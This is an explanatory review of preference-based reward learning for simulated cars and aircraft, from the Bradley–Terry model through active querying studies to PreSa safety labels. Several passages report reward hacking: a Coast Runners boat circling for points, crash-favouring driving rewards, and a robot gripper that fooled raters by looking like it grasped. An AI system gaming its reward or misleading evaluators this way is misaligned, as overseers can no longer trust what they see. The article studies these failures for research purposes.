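# Learning reward functions from human feedback for driving and flight control

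## How comparisons between manoeuvres become a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A reward function scores each moment of its behaviour, and training favours behaviour that scores well. Chess and timed laps come with a score, but there is no agreed formula for good handling of a vehicle, which involves path, smoothness, timing and margins. Some researchers therefore show a person two recorded manoeuvres, ask which is better, repeat this hundreds of times and fit a reward function to the answers. They have tried this on simulated cars, road planners, fast jets, air taxis and acrobatic drones. Each case raises the question of whether a skilled driver or pilot would approve of the resulting handling, and how to check that.

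### One car, and the terms that go with it

The Farama Foundation's *Highway*, a documentation page for the driving simulator highway-env, describes a 40-second drive in which a car shares a four-lane motorway with 50 other vehicles and its controller makes one decision per second. The state is the situation at a given moment, in this example the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours. An action is what the controller does next, such as changing lane or speeding up. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions from a drive.

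The reward function then gives each moment a number. According to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, most highway-env tasks use something like this:

reward = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

Here v is the car's speed, "collision" is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, and a and b are weights the designer picks. On the motorway the speed term runs from 20 to 30 metres per second. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the average return.

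Suppose a designer sets both weights to 1. A car that cruises at 25 metres per second for the full 40 seconds earns 0.5 each second, for a return of 20. A second car drives at its top speed of 30 metres per second and crashes in its thirtieth second, which ends the drive. It earns 30 and loses 1 for the crash, so its return is 29, higher than that of the car that didn't crash.

By convention, highway-env rescales its rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which in this example reverses the order of the two drives. The safe drive now gets 30 and the crash 29.5. The driving hasn't changed, but rescaling adds a small reward for every second the car survives. The developers give a related reason for forbidding negative rewards: a car that keeps losing points may learn to crash early to avoid losing more.

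### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The highway-env developers acknowledge that choosing a reward for realistic driving is hard, and they don't try to solve the problem. Researchers who have tried have a poor record. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of the reward functions, they could estimate the returns of two hypothetical outcomes, staying parked and crashing halfway to the destination. Seven gave the crash the higher return.

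They also calculated, for each of the nine reward functions, the crash rate above which leaving the car parked would score better than driving it. Even the lowest of these rates was 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where road-safety standards hardly apply, but the result still counts against the other eight.

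Designing a driving reward is hard partly because the designer has to measure progress, compliance with the law, fuel use, wear, passenger comfort and the effect on other road users, then weigh each against the rest. Anything left out has no effect on the reward. A reward for progress with no term for comfort can produce a car that lurches, and the motorway formula above has no penalty for a near miss. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) criticises driving rewards in general for having long treated safety as little more than a penalty for collisions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm and colleagues, 2026) adds that weighted sums are hard to tune and can end up putting comfort or efficiency ahead of safety.

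One fix is to reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, but this can teach the habit at the expense of the goal. Knox and colleagues found rewards of this kind in 13 of the 19 publications. In one racing system, the reward for staying central kept the car in the middle of the track even where the best line lay elsewhere. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported a worse case, which DeepMind (2020) also describes. A boat in the game Coast Runners got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

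Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, then adjusted the terms and retrained until they liked how it drove. Their judgement of the driving was therefore already deciding the reward, but informally and with no record of which driving they preferred to which.

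### Asking for comparisons instead

Learning from preferences turns that informal judgement into data. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that experts can recognise good handling but cannot always say why it is good. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is a simplification, since real experts can explain some of what they know. Similarly, in racing, most people can recognise a driver who wins with good sportsmanship, as Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, but it is difficult to express that in numbers.

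Asking experts to compare manoeuvres has advantages over asking them to score each one out of ten. Bewley and colleagues cite experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones, and varied less when making them. Several experts can also compare manoeuvres without agreeing on a common scale.

The other option is to have an expert demonstrate the task and copy the result. This takes a lot of skilled time, and for some machines few people can do it. A driver might also dislike a car that copied their driving perfectly. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that people want an automated car to drive more timidly than they do.

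A comparison provides less information than a demonstration, because it records only which of two trajectories the person preferred, while a demonstration supplies an action for every state along the way. Determining a reward function therefore takes many comparisons, and much of the research in this area is about reducing the number needed.

### From choices to numbers: the Bradley–Terry model

A preference label records which of two trajectories a rater chose. To get from labels to rewards, researchers need an assumption about how the rater chooses, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that the rater has some reward function in mind, tends to choose the trajectory with the higher return, and sometimes slips. If G_A and G_B are the two returns, then:

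P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp((G_B − G_A) / beta))

The number beta sets how error-prone the rater is in the model. If two overtaking manoeuvres have returns of 12 and 10, the rater chooses the better one with probability 0.88 when beta is 1 and 0.62 when beta is 4. As beta approaches zero, this probability approaches 1.

The probability that a person prefers one manoeuvre to another depends only on the difference between their returns, so returns of 112 and 110 give the same probabilities as any other pair that differs by 2. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since a player's predicted chance of winning depends on the gap between the two players' ratings.

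In practice the returns are unknown and the choices are known, so researchers run the model backwards. They look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the log-loss:

loss = − (sum over all labels of log P(chosen trajectory preferred to the other))

In the overtaking example with beta at 1, the label adds only 0.13 to the loss if the rater chose the manoeuvre with return 12. If the rater chose the other one, the label adds 2.13, which the fitting procedure can reduce substantially by changing the rewards until the two returns move closer or swap places. Each return is a sum over moments, so the procedure assigns a reward to every moment, although no rater scored individual moments. It raises the reward for moments that appear often in preferred trajectories.

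If all the trajectories are equally long, adding a constant to every reward shifts all the returns by the same amount, so the constant cannot be inferred from the labels. In the motorway example, that constant determined whether the safe drive had a higher return than the crash. A reward function can therefore fit every label without determining how a long cautious drive compares with a short reckless one. People may also not choose as the formula assumes, but most of the research on vehicles uses it or something close to it.

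The reward function in this formula can take several forms. A weighted sum multiplies measured quantities, called features, such as speed or distance, by fitted weights and adds the results. It is easy to read but limited in what it can express. A reward tree sorts each moment through a series of readable rules and looks up a reward at the end. A neural network can capture far more complicated preferences but is very hard to inspect.

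### The 2017 training loop, and a car that stopped overtaking

The method in its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Earlier researchers had learned from comparisons in small problems with hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and ran a cycle:

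1. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces trajectories.
2. A rater watches pairs of clips from them, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The software refits the reward function to all the labels so far.
4. Reinforcement learning retrains the policy on the new reward, which leads to new trajectories.

The steps run in parallel, so no step holds up another. The researchers trained several reward networks and chose the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people misclick and lose concentration even when the right answer is obvious.

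Collecting labels throughout training matters because the policy's behaviour changes as it learns. When the researchers collected labels only at the start, the raters never judged the policy's later behaviour. The reward function captured just part of the task, and the policy exploited the gap. In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not learn to win them, so the rallies went on and on.

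Christiano and colleagues ran one of their tests on Enduro, an Atari racing game that awards points for passing other cars. They wanted a car that kept level with the traffic instead, which the game doesn't score. Raters had written instructions to prefer clips in which the car neither passed nor was passed, and to accept an empty road. After roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the car stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, also used human choices to train an Enduro car to stay alongside others.

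About an hour of human labelling was enough to replace the game's own objective with one that produced a different style of driving. That is an achievement, but there is little evidence of how good the driving was. The researchers set the goal, gave the labels themselves and published videos of the outcome. They could only judge the driving by eye because they had no true reward to measure it against. A study of real pilots would have the same problem.

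Raters who judge by eye can be fooled. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. Drivers or pilots rating replays could be misled in the same way, because they see only the replay and training favours whatever looks good in it.

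### Programs that stand in for people

Many studies use a synthetic oracle instead of human raters. The oracle is a program that calculates each trajectory's return under a reward function the experimenters wrote, then selects the trajectory with the higher return. The main reason is cost. Bewley and colleagues, for example, wanted large numbers of labels on several flying tasks, which would have been expensive and hard to collect from pilots. As Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, most preference research in robotics uses synthetic oracles.

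An oracle also lets experimenters measure how closely the learned reward matches the right answer, because they know what that answer is. They can repeat the run ten times, halve the number of labels, or add errors on purpose and see what fails. They can't do this with a pilot, whose true preferences are unknown.

But a good result with an oracle shows only that the method can recover a reward function that somebody has already written. It does not show whether a pilot would endorse that function, and researchers ask people for comparisons because reward functions are hard to write. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, calls training on such idealised teachers unrealistic for much the same reason.

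An oracle's comparisons can also depend on quantities that a person cannot observe. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the standard reward functions for the simulated robots in their 2017 experiments, because torque is not visible in a video. Similarly, a pilot watching a replay cannot feel the g-force.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents with human labels and with an oracle's labels. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from about half as useful as the oracle's to equally useful. On most of the Atari games they did similarly or slightly worse. They did better in ordinary Enduro, where the goal is to overtake other cars. A car that acts at random rarely passes another, so an oracle tied to the score had little to reward early on. Human raters gave credit for any progress towards passing, and the car trained on their labels beat one trained on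 the actual score with the same kind of learning algorithm. Each task had only one run with human labels, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

Later tests with people have often been small. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 labels on a simulated window-opening task. The screen showed them each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so it is hard to say how independent of it their judgements were.

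A newer substitute is a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images and text. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses one for part of the labelling on robot-arm tasks, which cuts the number of oracle queries by up to 80%. In the Gran Turismo racing work by Ma and colleagues, a vision-language model compares the trained drivers in pairs each round, and one of the researchers then comments on the highest-ranked driver.

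## A simulated car that learns a driver's priorities

Christiano and colleagues used roughly 1,300 comparisons to teach a neural network one driving habit. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues aimed to use fewer in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, published the same year (2017). Their reward function is a weighted sum of a few features, so there are only a few numbers to learn, and their software chooses the two manoeuvres that would be most useful to show next. Several later studies reuse their driving problem and most of their mathematics.

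### Two cars on a three-lane road

The simulator shows two cars on a flat three-lane road, viewed from above. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that represents the whole scene with eight numbers, four for each car: position across the road, position along it, heading and speed. One car always starts in the right-hand lane and moves into the middle lane. The rater sees two options for what the other car does and picks one.

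There are four features: staying near the centre of a lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road, and keeping clear of the other car. The software adds up each feature over the manoeuvre, and then:

return = w1 × lane + w2 × speed + w3 × heading + w4 × clearance

Learning a driver's priorities means finding the four weights. Doubling all of them would leave every preference unchanged, so the researchers only consider weight vectors with a length of at most 1. Once the software has the weights, it searches directly for the steering and acceleration that give the highest return, without training a policy.

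The weights can only express what the features measure. Katz and colleagues give this formula for clearance at each moment, where dx is the distance between the cars across the road and dy the distance along it:

clearance = − exp(−(7 dx² + 3 dy²))

Two cars in exactly the same place score −1 on clearance. The lane centres are 0.17 apart, so two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes score −0.82, which is nearly as bad, although this happens in every overtake on a real motorway. Raising the weight on clearance increases both penalties in the same proportion, so this reward function cannot represent the preferences of a rater who hates crashes but doesn't mind having a car alongside.

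### One answer, step by step

The software never commits to a single set of weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all the possible ones, and each answer moves probability towards the weights that made that answer likely. This is Bayes' rule:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(answer, if w were the true weights)

The last term comes from the Bradley–Terry model, with beta set to 1.

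Suppose there are only two features, speed and clearance, and four candidate sets of weights, all equally likely at first. In manoeuvre A the car passes closely by a slower car, and in manoeuvre B it stays behind. A scores 2 points more than B on speed and 2 points less on clearance, and the rater picks B.

| Weights (speed, clearance) | Return of A minus return of B | Probability of picking B | Before the answer | After the answer |
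|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| (0, 1) | −2.0 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The driver in the first row, who cares only about speed, would gain 2 points from A and pick B only 12% of the time. Multiplying 0.12 by the old probability of 0.25 gives 0.03. The same step gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.22 for the other rows, and dividing all four results by their total of 0.5 gives the last column. The answer changes the average weights from 0.6 for both features to 0.4 for speed and 0.8 for clearance.

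The candidate who cares only about speed is now unlikely but still possible, because the rater may have made a mistake. A few answers the other way would raise that candidate's probability again. The real problem has four weights that can take any value, so a table can't list every combination. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, represent the distribution with 1,000 sampled weight vectors, which lie closer together where the probability is higher.

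### Choosing the next question

Some questions waste the rater's time. If A were 2 points better than B on both speed and clearance, all four candidates would predict A, so that answer would barely help distinguish between them.

Sadigh and colleagues measure the value of an answer by the volume it removes from the distribution, which is 1 minus the average probability of that answer under the current candidates. Because the answer isn't available in advance, the software calculates the volume each of the two possible answers would remove and takes the smaller. It then searches for the question with the largest guaranteed removal. This is only 0.09 for the one-sided question above, but 0.5 for the question about squeezing past, because the four candidates split evenly on it.

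Asking the same question again would be less useful, because after the first answer the candidates already lean towards B and the guarantee drops to 0.35. A new question in which A gains 4 points of speed for 2 points of clearance would guarantee 0.49. Choosing questions this way narrows the estimate of the rate at which this driver trades speed for clearance.

Finding the best possible sequence of questions is computationally intractable, and this method looks only one question ahead. Bıyık and Sadigh restate a guarantee that it still needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best strategy to remove at least 90% as much volume. The proof assumes that people answer according to the formula and that the software finds the best question each time.

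Volume removal can rate a useless question as highly as a good one. If the two manoeuvres are identical, every candidate set of weights gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer then removes 0.5 of the volume, as much as the best question in the example is guaranteed to remove, but reveals nothing about the driver. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaces volume with information gain, which measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. The squeezing-past question then scores 0.25 bits and the identical pair scores zero. In simulations with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights, information gain learned faster than volume removal in every environment, and its questions drew fewer wrong answers from the simulated raters, especially early on. Letting raters answer "about equal" also fixed the flaw in volume removal, but information gain still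 did better.

The software composes both manoeuvres from scratch, adjusting the controls until the question is as informative as possible. The motion only has to be physically feasible, and neither measure requires it to look like driving. Katz and colleagues give an example generated using information gain. In one option the car repeatedly crashes into the other vehicle, and in the second it leaves the road and starts going backwards. The choice reveals something about how the rater weighs collisions against leaving the road, but it is a poor way to find out how they like to be driven.

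### Measuring success with and without a right answer

In simulations with a synthetic oracle, researchers usually score the results by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the oracle's true weights and the estimated ones. Alignment is 1 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction. If the true weights in the two-feature example were (0, 1), the single answer would have raised alignment from 0.71 to 0.89.

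Sadigh and colleagues compared their method with one that did not actively choose its questions and one that did not generate its own manoeuvres. Their method converged on the true driving reward faster than either.

Katz and colleagues then ran a study with real people. They report that the participants ended up with similar reward functions. These produced safe driving, but the best trajectories for different people were almost indistinguishable.

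One explanation is that people agree about how to drive on a nearly empty road. The other is that they differ in ways the four features can't express, in which case the method would produce a car that drives much the same way for everyone, however carefully it chose its questions. The later studies offer evidence on which explanation is right.

### Asking in batches

Generating good questions one at a time is slow. On the driving task, Bıyık and Sadigh found that it took 79.2 seconds per question, so a rater would spend 3.3 hours waiting for 150 questions, not counting the time to answer them. Their alternative method generates ten questions at once. It averaged 5.5 seconds per question, which would cut the total wait to about 14 minutes.

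When the software chooses ten questions at once, it cannot use the answer to the first to improve the second. The ten highest-scoring questions also tend to be nearly identical. The best remedy tested starts with 500,000 randomly sampled pairs of manoeuvres and keeps the 200 that make the most informative questions. The software then finds the two most similar questions, discards the less informative one, and repeats this until ten remain.

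To see how much information batching loses, the researchers ran an abstract test with no vehicle, in which the controls set the features directly. Over ten runs, choosing questions one at a time took the fewest questions to reach a given alignment, choosing them in batches took more, and choosing them at random took the most. The theoretical guarantee is ten times weaker for batches of ten, because its proof relies on the pessimistic assumption that nine of the ten questions contribute nothing.

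On two of the other simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball, the one-at-a-time method did surprisingly badly, worse than the batch method. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search for the best question got stuck on poor ones. The batch method avoids this because it picks questions from a ready-made list.

That list also makes the timing comparison uneven, because the slow method had to generate each question from scratch. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that a list would not have solved the slow method's speed problem, because it would still have to resample the weights after every answer.

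The researchers then had ten people each answer 150 questions about the driving task. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), an extended version of the work, gives their ages as 18 to 53. In a scenario where the researchers fixed the speed and the software controlled only the steering, they judged that about 70 questions were enough for the car to drive safely and sensibly.

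Eight of the ten people ended up with very similar weights. According to the 2024 paper, the researchers had told everyone to aim for safe and efficient driving, so some of their agreement comes from the instruction rather than from priorities they already shared.

Of the two exceptions, one preferred crashing to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of keeping up speed. The first person has unusual priorities, but the second may have ordinary ones and have misread the picture. The software cannot distinguish these cases because it fits weights to both sets of answers in the same way. The only difference in its results was greater uncertainty about both people.

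### Asking which feature decided it

A person choosing between two manoeuvres usually knows more than the choice reveals. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also asked people after each comparison which feature was most responsible for their preference.

They used seven features. Four measure much the same things as before, and the other three are the distance to the edge of the road, a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. They also built a pool of 7,000 questions in advance from 40 traffic scenes and 19 plausible reward functions, having discarded reward functions that encouraged behaviour such as crashing. Every manoeuvre in the pool is the best one under some reward function, so raters were in effect comparing whole sets of priorities rather than choosing between two senseless manoeuvres.

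The model for the second answer resembles the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater names feature f) ∝ exp(beta_f × weight of f × size of the difference in f)

A rater is likely to name a feature if it matters a lot to them and differs a lot between the two manoeuvres. A higher beta_f means fewer mistakes, the opposite of beta in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rater in the two-feature example says clearance decided their choice, and beta_f is 1, the probability of the candidate that cares only about clearance rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

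Basu and colleagues first tested this on simulated raters with 20 different sets of true weights, asking up to 40 questions for each set. With the feature question included, the estimated weights came closer to the true ones, and the resulting driving earned more of the true reward. The advantage remained when the simulated raters made mistakes.

To find out how many mistakes to simulate, the researchers ran a pilot with a few real people. Unexpectedly, the participants' ordinary comparisons were more accurate when a feature question came with them. Based on the fitted error rates, if two manoeuvres' returns differ by half a point, people would pick the better one 69% of the time without feature questions and 94% with them.

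Most of the participants believed that having to explain a choice made them choose more carefully. But the software also selected different pairs when it was going to ask about features. It favoured pairs that differed in only a few features, and these may just be easier to compare.

Raters don't always know which feature decided their choice. In simulations with one set of true weights, letting them skip the feature question raised the probability on weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the researchers changed their model of the rater to anticipate skipping, that probability fell to 0.23. They had expected a more accurate model to help, and could only suggest that it interacts badly with volume removal.

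Ten students, all with at least a year's driving experience, took part in the main study. Each answered 20 questions of each type, which gave two reward functions per person. The students then saw both resulting cars in ten new traffic scenes and chose the one they preferred. They picked the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher for doing what they wanted, being a car they would like to ride in, and combining safety with efficiency.

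This is better evidence than a high alignment score, because the people whose priorities the software was meant to learn judged the finished driving. But adding a feature question to each of the twenty comparisons doubles the number of answers from twenty to forty, so the study does not show whether a feature answer is more useful than one extra comparison. The participants didn't seem to mind the additional work, and rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness.

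### Adding a feature that nobody wrote

Asking about features only works for features that someone has thought of. Katz and colleagues kept the four hand-written features and added a fifth, learned by a small neural network. The network's inputs are the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. Training adjusts the network and the weights on all five features so that the combined reward predicts the rater's choices.

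The researchers recruited 15 licensed drivers. Each first answered 100 questions that the software chose for them, then 75 that were the same for everyone. The network learned from 70 of the first 100 answers. The researchers used the other 30 to select the best networks and the 75 shared questions to test them.

They also changed how the software picks questions, to avoid the crashing and reversing cars. It looks for two likely sets of weights that are far apart and shows the best trajectory for each. Katz had earlier used this approach for air-taxi landings.

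The fifth feature improved predictions on the test questions for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose choices the four hand-written features already predicted best. The gains were largest for people those features described badly. This counts against the idea that drivers in this simulator all want the same thing.

With only the four features, the best trajectories were again almost identical for everyone except one participant, who had chosen many clips of cars going backwards and whose car began by reversing. With the fifth feature, the trajectories varied from person to person, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The exception was the trajectory for the participant whom the extra feature hadn't helped.

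Katz and colleagues mapped what the network had learned for one participant. Its output was low close to the other car and off the road, and highest just to the other car's left, which they interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic. The map was the same in front of the other car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars and not which one was ahead. When the researchers added an input showing whether the gap was growing or shrinking, they found that this driver preferred to be in front. They didn't have to write the feature by hand, but they still had to choose the network's inputs.

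The study measured how well the reward predicts choices between clips. Unlike the students in the feature-question study, none of the 15 participants said whether they liked the resulting car. The researchers judged the variety and safety of the trajectories by looking at them. A good next test would be whether people can pick out their own car from among other people's.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

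A more obvious way to personalise a car is to record how its owner drives and copy that. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption that people want a car to drive as they do, in a study of 15 students.

In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated route using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The route had 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning at traffic lights. The students later returned as passengers and rode through some of those tasks, grouped into four tests. In each test they experienced four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was their own.

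In pilot runs, some people recognised their own driving from the jerks caused by the simulator's over-sensitive steering and under-sensitive brakes. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed the recorded paths, changed the scenery and shuffled the order of the tasks.

After each ride, the students rated it for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave every style a defensiveness score, based on measurements like the distance to the car in front, the speed at an intersection and how early the driver braked.

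On average, the students preferred a style that was significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). On each test, between 46% and 67% of them failed to identify their own style, and the correlation in defensiveness between their actual style and the one they thought was theirs was only 0.40. Yet between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and the correlation in defensiveness between that style and the one they preferred was 0.86. One student, riding along with their own recorded driving, said the car left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

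The finding that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive deserves a closer look before anyone builds on it. Six of the 15 participants never preferred another style to their own. The shift towards defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tests. The p-value calculation also counts one person's choices on different tests as independent evidence, which makes the sample seem larger than 15 people.

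On the first test, the students chose a more aggressive style than their own. This probably has more to do with the options than with the students. Scores are relative to the participants, so the average student should score close to zero. On this test the aggressive car scored −0.77 and the defensive car −0.22, so a student who picked either one was likely choosing a more aggressive style than their own.

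The same reasoning makes the third test, stopping at a light and then turning left, the most convincing. The aggressive car scored −1.82 and the defensive one 0.77. Choosing between those two at random would have shifted the average towards aggression, but the students' choices shifted it significantly towards defensiveness. The overall finding also agrees with older research, cited by Basu and colleagues, showing that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control of the car. The direction of the effect is therefore believable, but its size is unknown because the students could only choose the best of four styles, in a simulator that didn't move.

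### What this does to learning from demonstrations

Learning a reward from demonstrations is usually done with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that would make the recorded driving nearly optimal. If the method works perfectly, it recovers the priorities behind the way a person drives. According to Basu and colleagues, those are the wrong priorities for a car in which that person is a passenger. More demonstrations would not help, because they would still only show how the person drives.

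Asking drivers to demonstrate the style they would like doesn't easily solve the problem, because many of them believe they already drive that way. Asking them to approve a car that drives like them doesn't help either, because they would agree and then find it too aggressive.

Comparisons avoid the problem because the rater only has to react to the driving and doesn't need to know whose it is. Demonstrations can still provide a starting point. Bıyık describes a method that first uses them to narrow the distribution over the weights, then refines it with comparison questions. If the demonstrations lean towards aggressive driving, though, the method will have to use some of those questions to correct that bias.

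The rater's viewpoint also matters. The students in the 2017 study saw the road from a passenger's position for up to four minutes at a time, while the raters in the weight-learning studies saw two small cars from above. Someone might well approve of a tight overtake when watching from above but dislike it from inside the car. The car would then learn a spectator's preference from comparisons made from above.

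Preferences also seem to depend on the situation. The gap between the students' own style and their preferred one varied significantly from test to test. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) describes a passenger who is happy to let another car merge, gets frustrated with how that car behaves, and then wants to overtake it. With a single set of weights, the second choice would look like a mistake. Basu therefore linked comparisons into short sequences and fitted two sets of weights per person, one for each mood.

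In the user study, the two sets did not differ significantly for individual people, so the moods may not have existed, or the sequences may not have provoked them. The weights differed between people mostly for the lane centre and the edges of the road, and were very similar for speed and avoiding collisions.

Basu also had participants rate five trajectories for each test scene, a check the earlier studies had not made. Two were best under the participant's learned weights, two were best under slightly altered versions of those weights, and one came from random weights. Most people rated the first two highly, the altered ones low and the random one lowest. The learned weights were evidently precise enough for people to notice slight changes to them.

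## Driving simulators in which people judge safety separately from quality

A rater comparing two driving clips may prefer one because the car made faster progress, drove more smoothly or kept further from danger. The label doesn't record which of these decided the choice.

A reward function fitted to such labels also lets a large enough benefit outweigh danger. Suppose it gives a car 1 point for every second saved and takes away 20 for a crash. At a junction, the car can wait or pull into a gap that saves 3 seconds but carries a 10% risk of a crash. Pulling out gains 3 points and loses 2 on average, so the car learns to pull out. With a crash penalty of 50, it would learn to wait, but it would still learn to pull out if the gap saved 6 seconds at the same risk.

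Researchers can instead ask people about safety separately and treat their answers as a requirement that extra speed can't offset. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) do this in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* with a method called PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment).

### Training a car on two kinds of answer

For PreSa, people compare clips in pairs, judging only how well the car does its task, and separately label each clip safe or unsafe. A clip can be preferred and still be labeled unsafe, for example if the car reaches its destination first by forcing its way through traffic. People label all the clips before training starts, and the car does not drive in the simulator while it learns.

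Unlike the methods in the previous sections, PreSa never fits a reward function. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in a learned reward accumulate over a long drive and end up in the policy. They instead adjust the policy directly until its choices agree with the labels, so engineers have no reward function to inspect.

Training starts with a policy that copies all the recorded driving, good and bad. The software keeps this copy as a reference and gives every clip a score:

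score = c × (sum over the clip of log [P(action under the new policy) / P(action under the copy)])

Here c is a constant. A clip scores highly if the new policy is more likely than the copy to do what the car in the clip did. The scores then take the place of returns in the Bradley–Terry model, and training raises the scores of preferred clips relative to the clips they beat. For safety, the software compares each score with the average over all clips. Safe clips should score above the average and unsafe ones below it:

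P(correct safety label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y × (score − average score)))

where y is 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one.

Suppose a clip contains three decisions, and the new policy is twice as likely as the copy to make each one. With c at 1, the clip scores 3 × log 2, or 2.08. The other clip in the pair scores 0, which is also the average. If the rater preferred the first clip, the model assigns that choice a probability of 0.89, so the score fits the preference well. If the rater also called the first clip unsafe, the model assigns that label a probability of only 0.11, so the safety part of training lowers the score.

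To settle such conflicts, Gong and colleagues set a threshold, delta, for the average probability of the correct safety label. Training fits the preferences as closely as possible while keeping that average above delta. The software increases the weight on safety when the average is below delta and reduces it when the average is above, so people don't have to decide how to weigh a crash against time.

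Gong and colleagues first require every clip to reach delta, but then relax the rule so that only an average must reach it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, which is about language models, calls the risk of doing this "safety compensation", where excessive caution in some cases can make up for danger in others. For a car, hesitating at empty junctions could offset pulling out in front of a lorry.

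The threshold also applies to recorded clips, but the trained car will produce new ones. Gong and colleagues prove that the average on the recorded clips gets closer to the true average as the dataset grows, but the proof only covers new clips from the same source as the old ones. A car with a new policy gets into different situations, so the proof doesn't support their conclusion that a policy that meets the threshold will very probably stay safe in use. PreSa also has no hard limit that blocks a dangerous command while the car is moving.

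### People judge the finished cars

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa with real human feedback on two highway-env tasks, Intersection and U-Turn. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the car in Intersection crosses a junction without traffic lights among other vehicles, and the car in U-Turn overtakes blocking vehicles on a two-lane U-turn. In both tasks, the car had to reach its destination as fast as possible without colliding.

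Human labels could reward keeping a safe distance, which the simulator's usual reward leaves out. The Farama Foundation omitted this deliberately and expects a car to learn to keep its distance anyway, because the vehicle in front might brake at any time. A rater can label a clip unsafe because the car follows too closely, even if no crash follows. Gong and colleagues don't say whether their raters did so, or how they defined "safe".

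To get varied clips, the researchers trained several policies with different cost functions and saved versions from partway through training. Raters gave task preferences, safety labels and "general preferences", which covered task and safety together. The researchers collected each kind of answer in a separate run, with the clips in a new order, to reduce the influence of earlier judgements on later ones. They do not report how many people took part or how many labels they collected.

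People then judged the trained cars without knowing which method had produced each drive. One comparison car learned only from the general preferences. Another used Safe RLHF, a method from language-model training that fits separate reward and cost models, then trains a policy on both.

| Method | Intersection: drives judged safe | U-Turn: drives judged safe | Intersection: task score | U-Turn: task score |
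|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| General preferences only | 80% | 73% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

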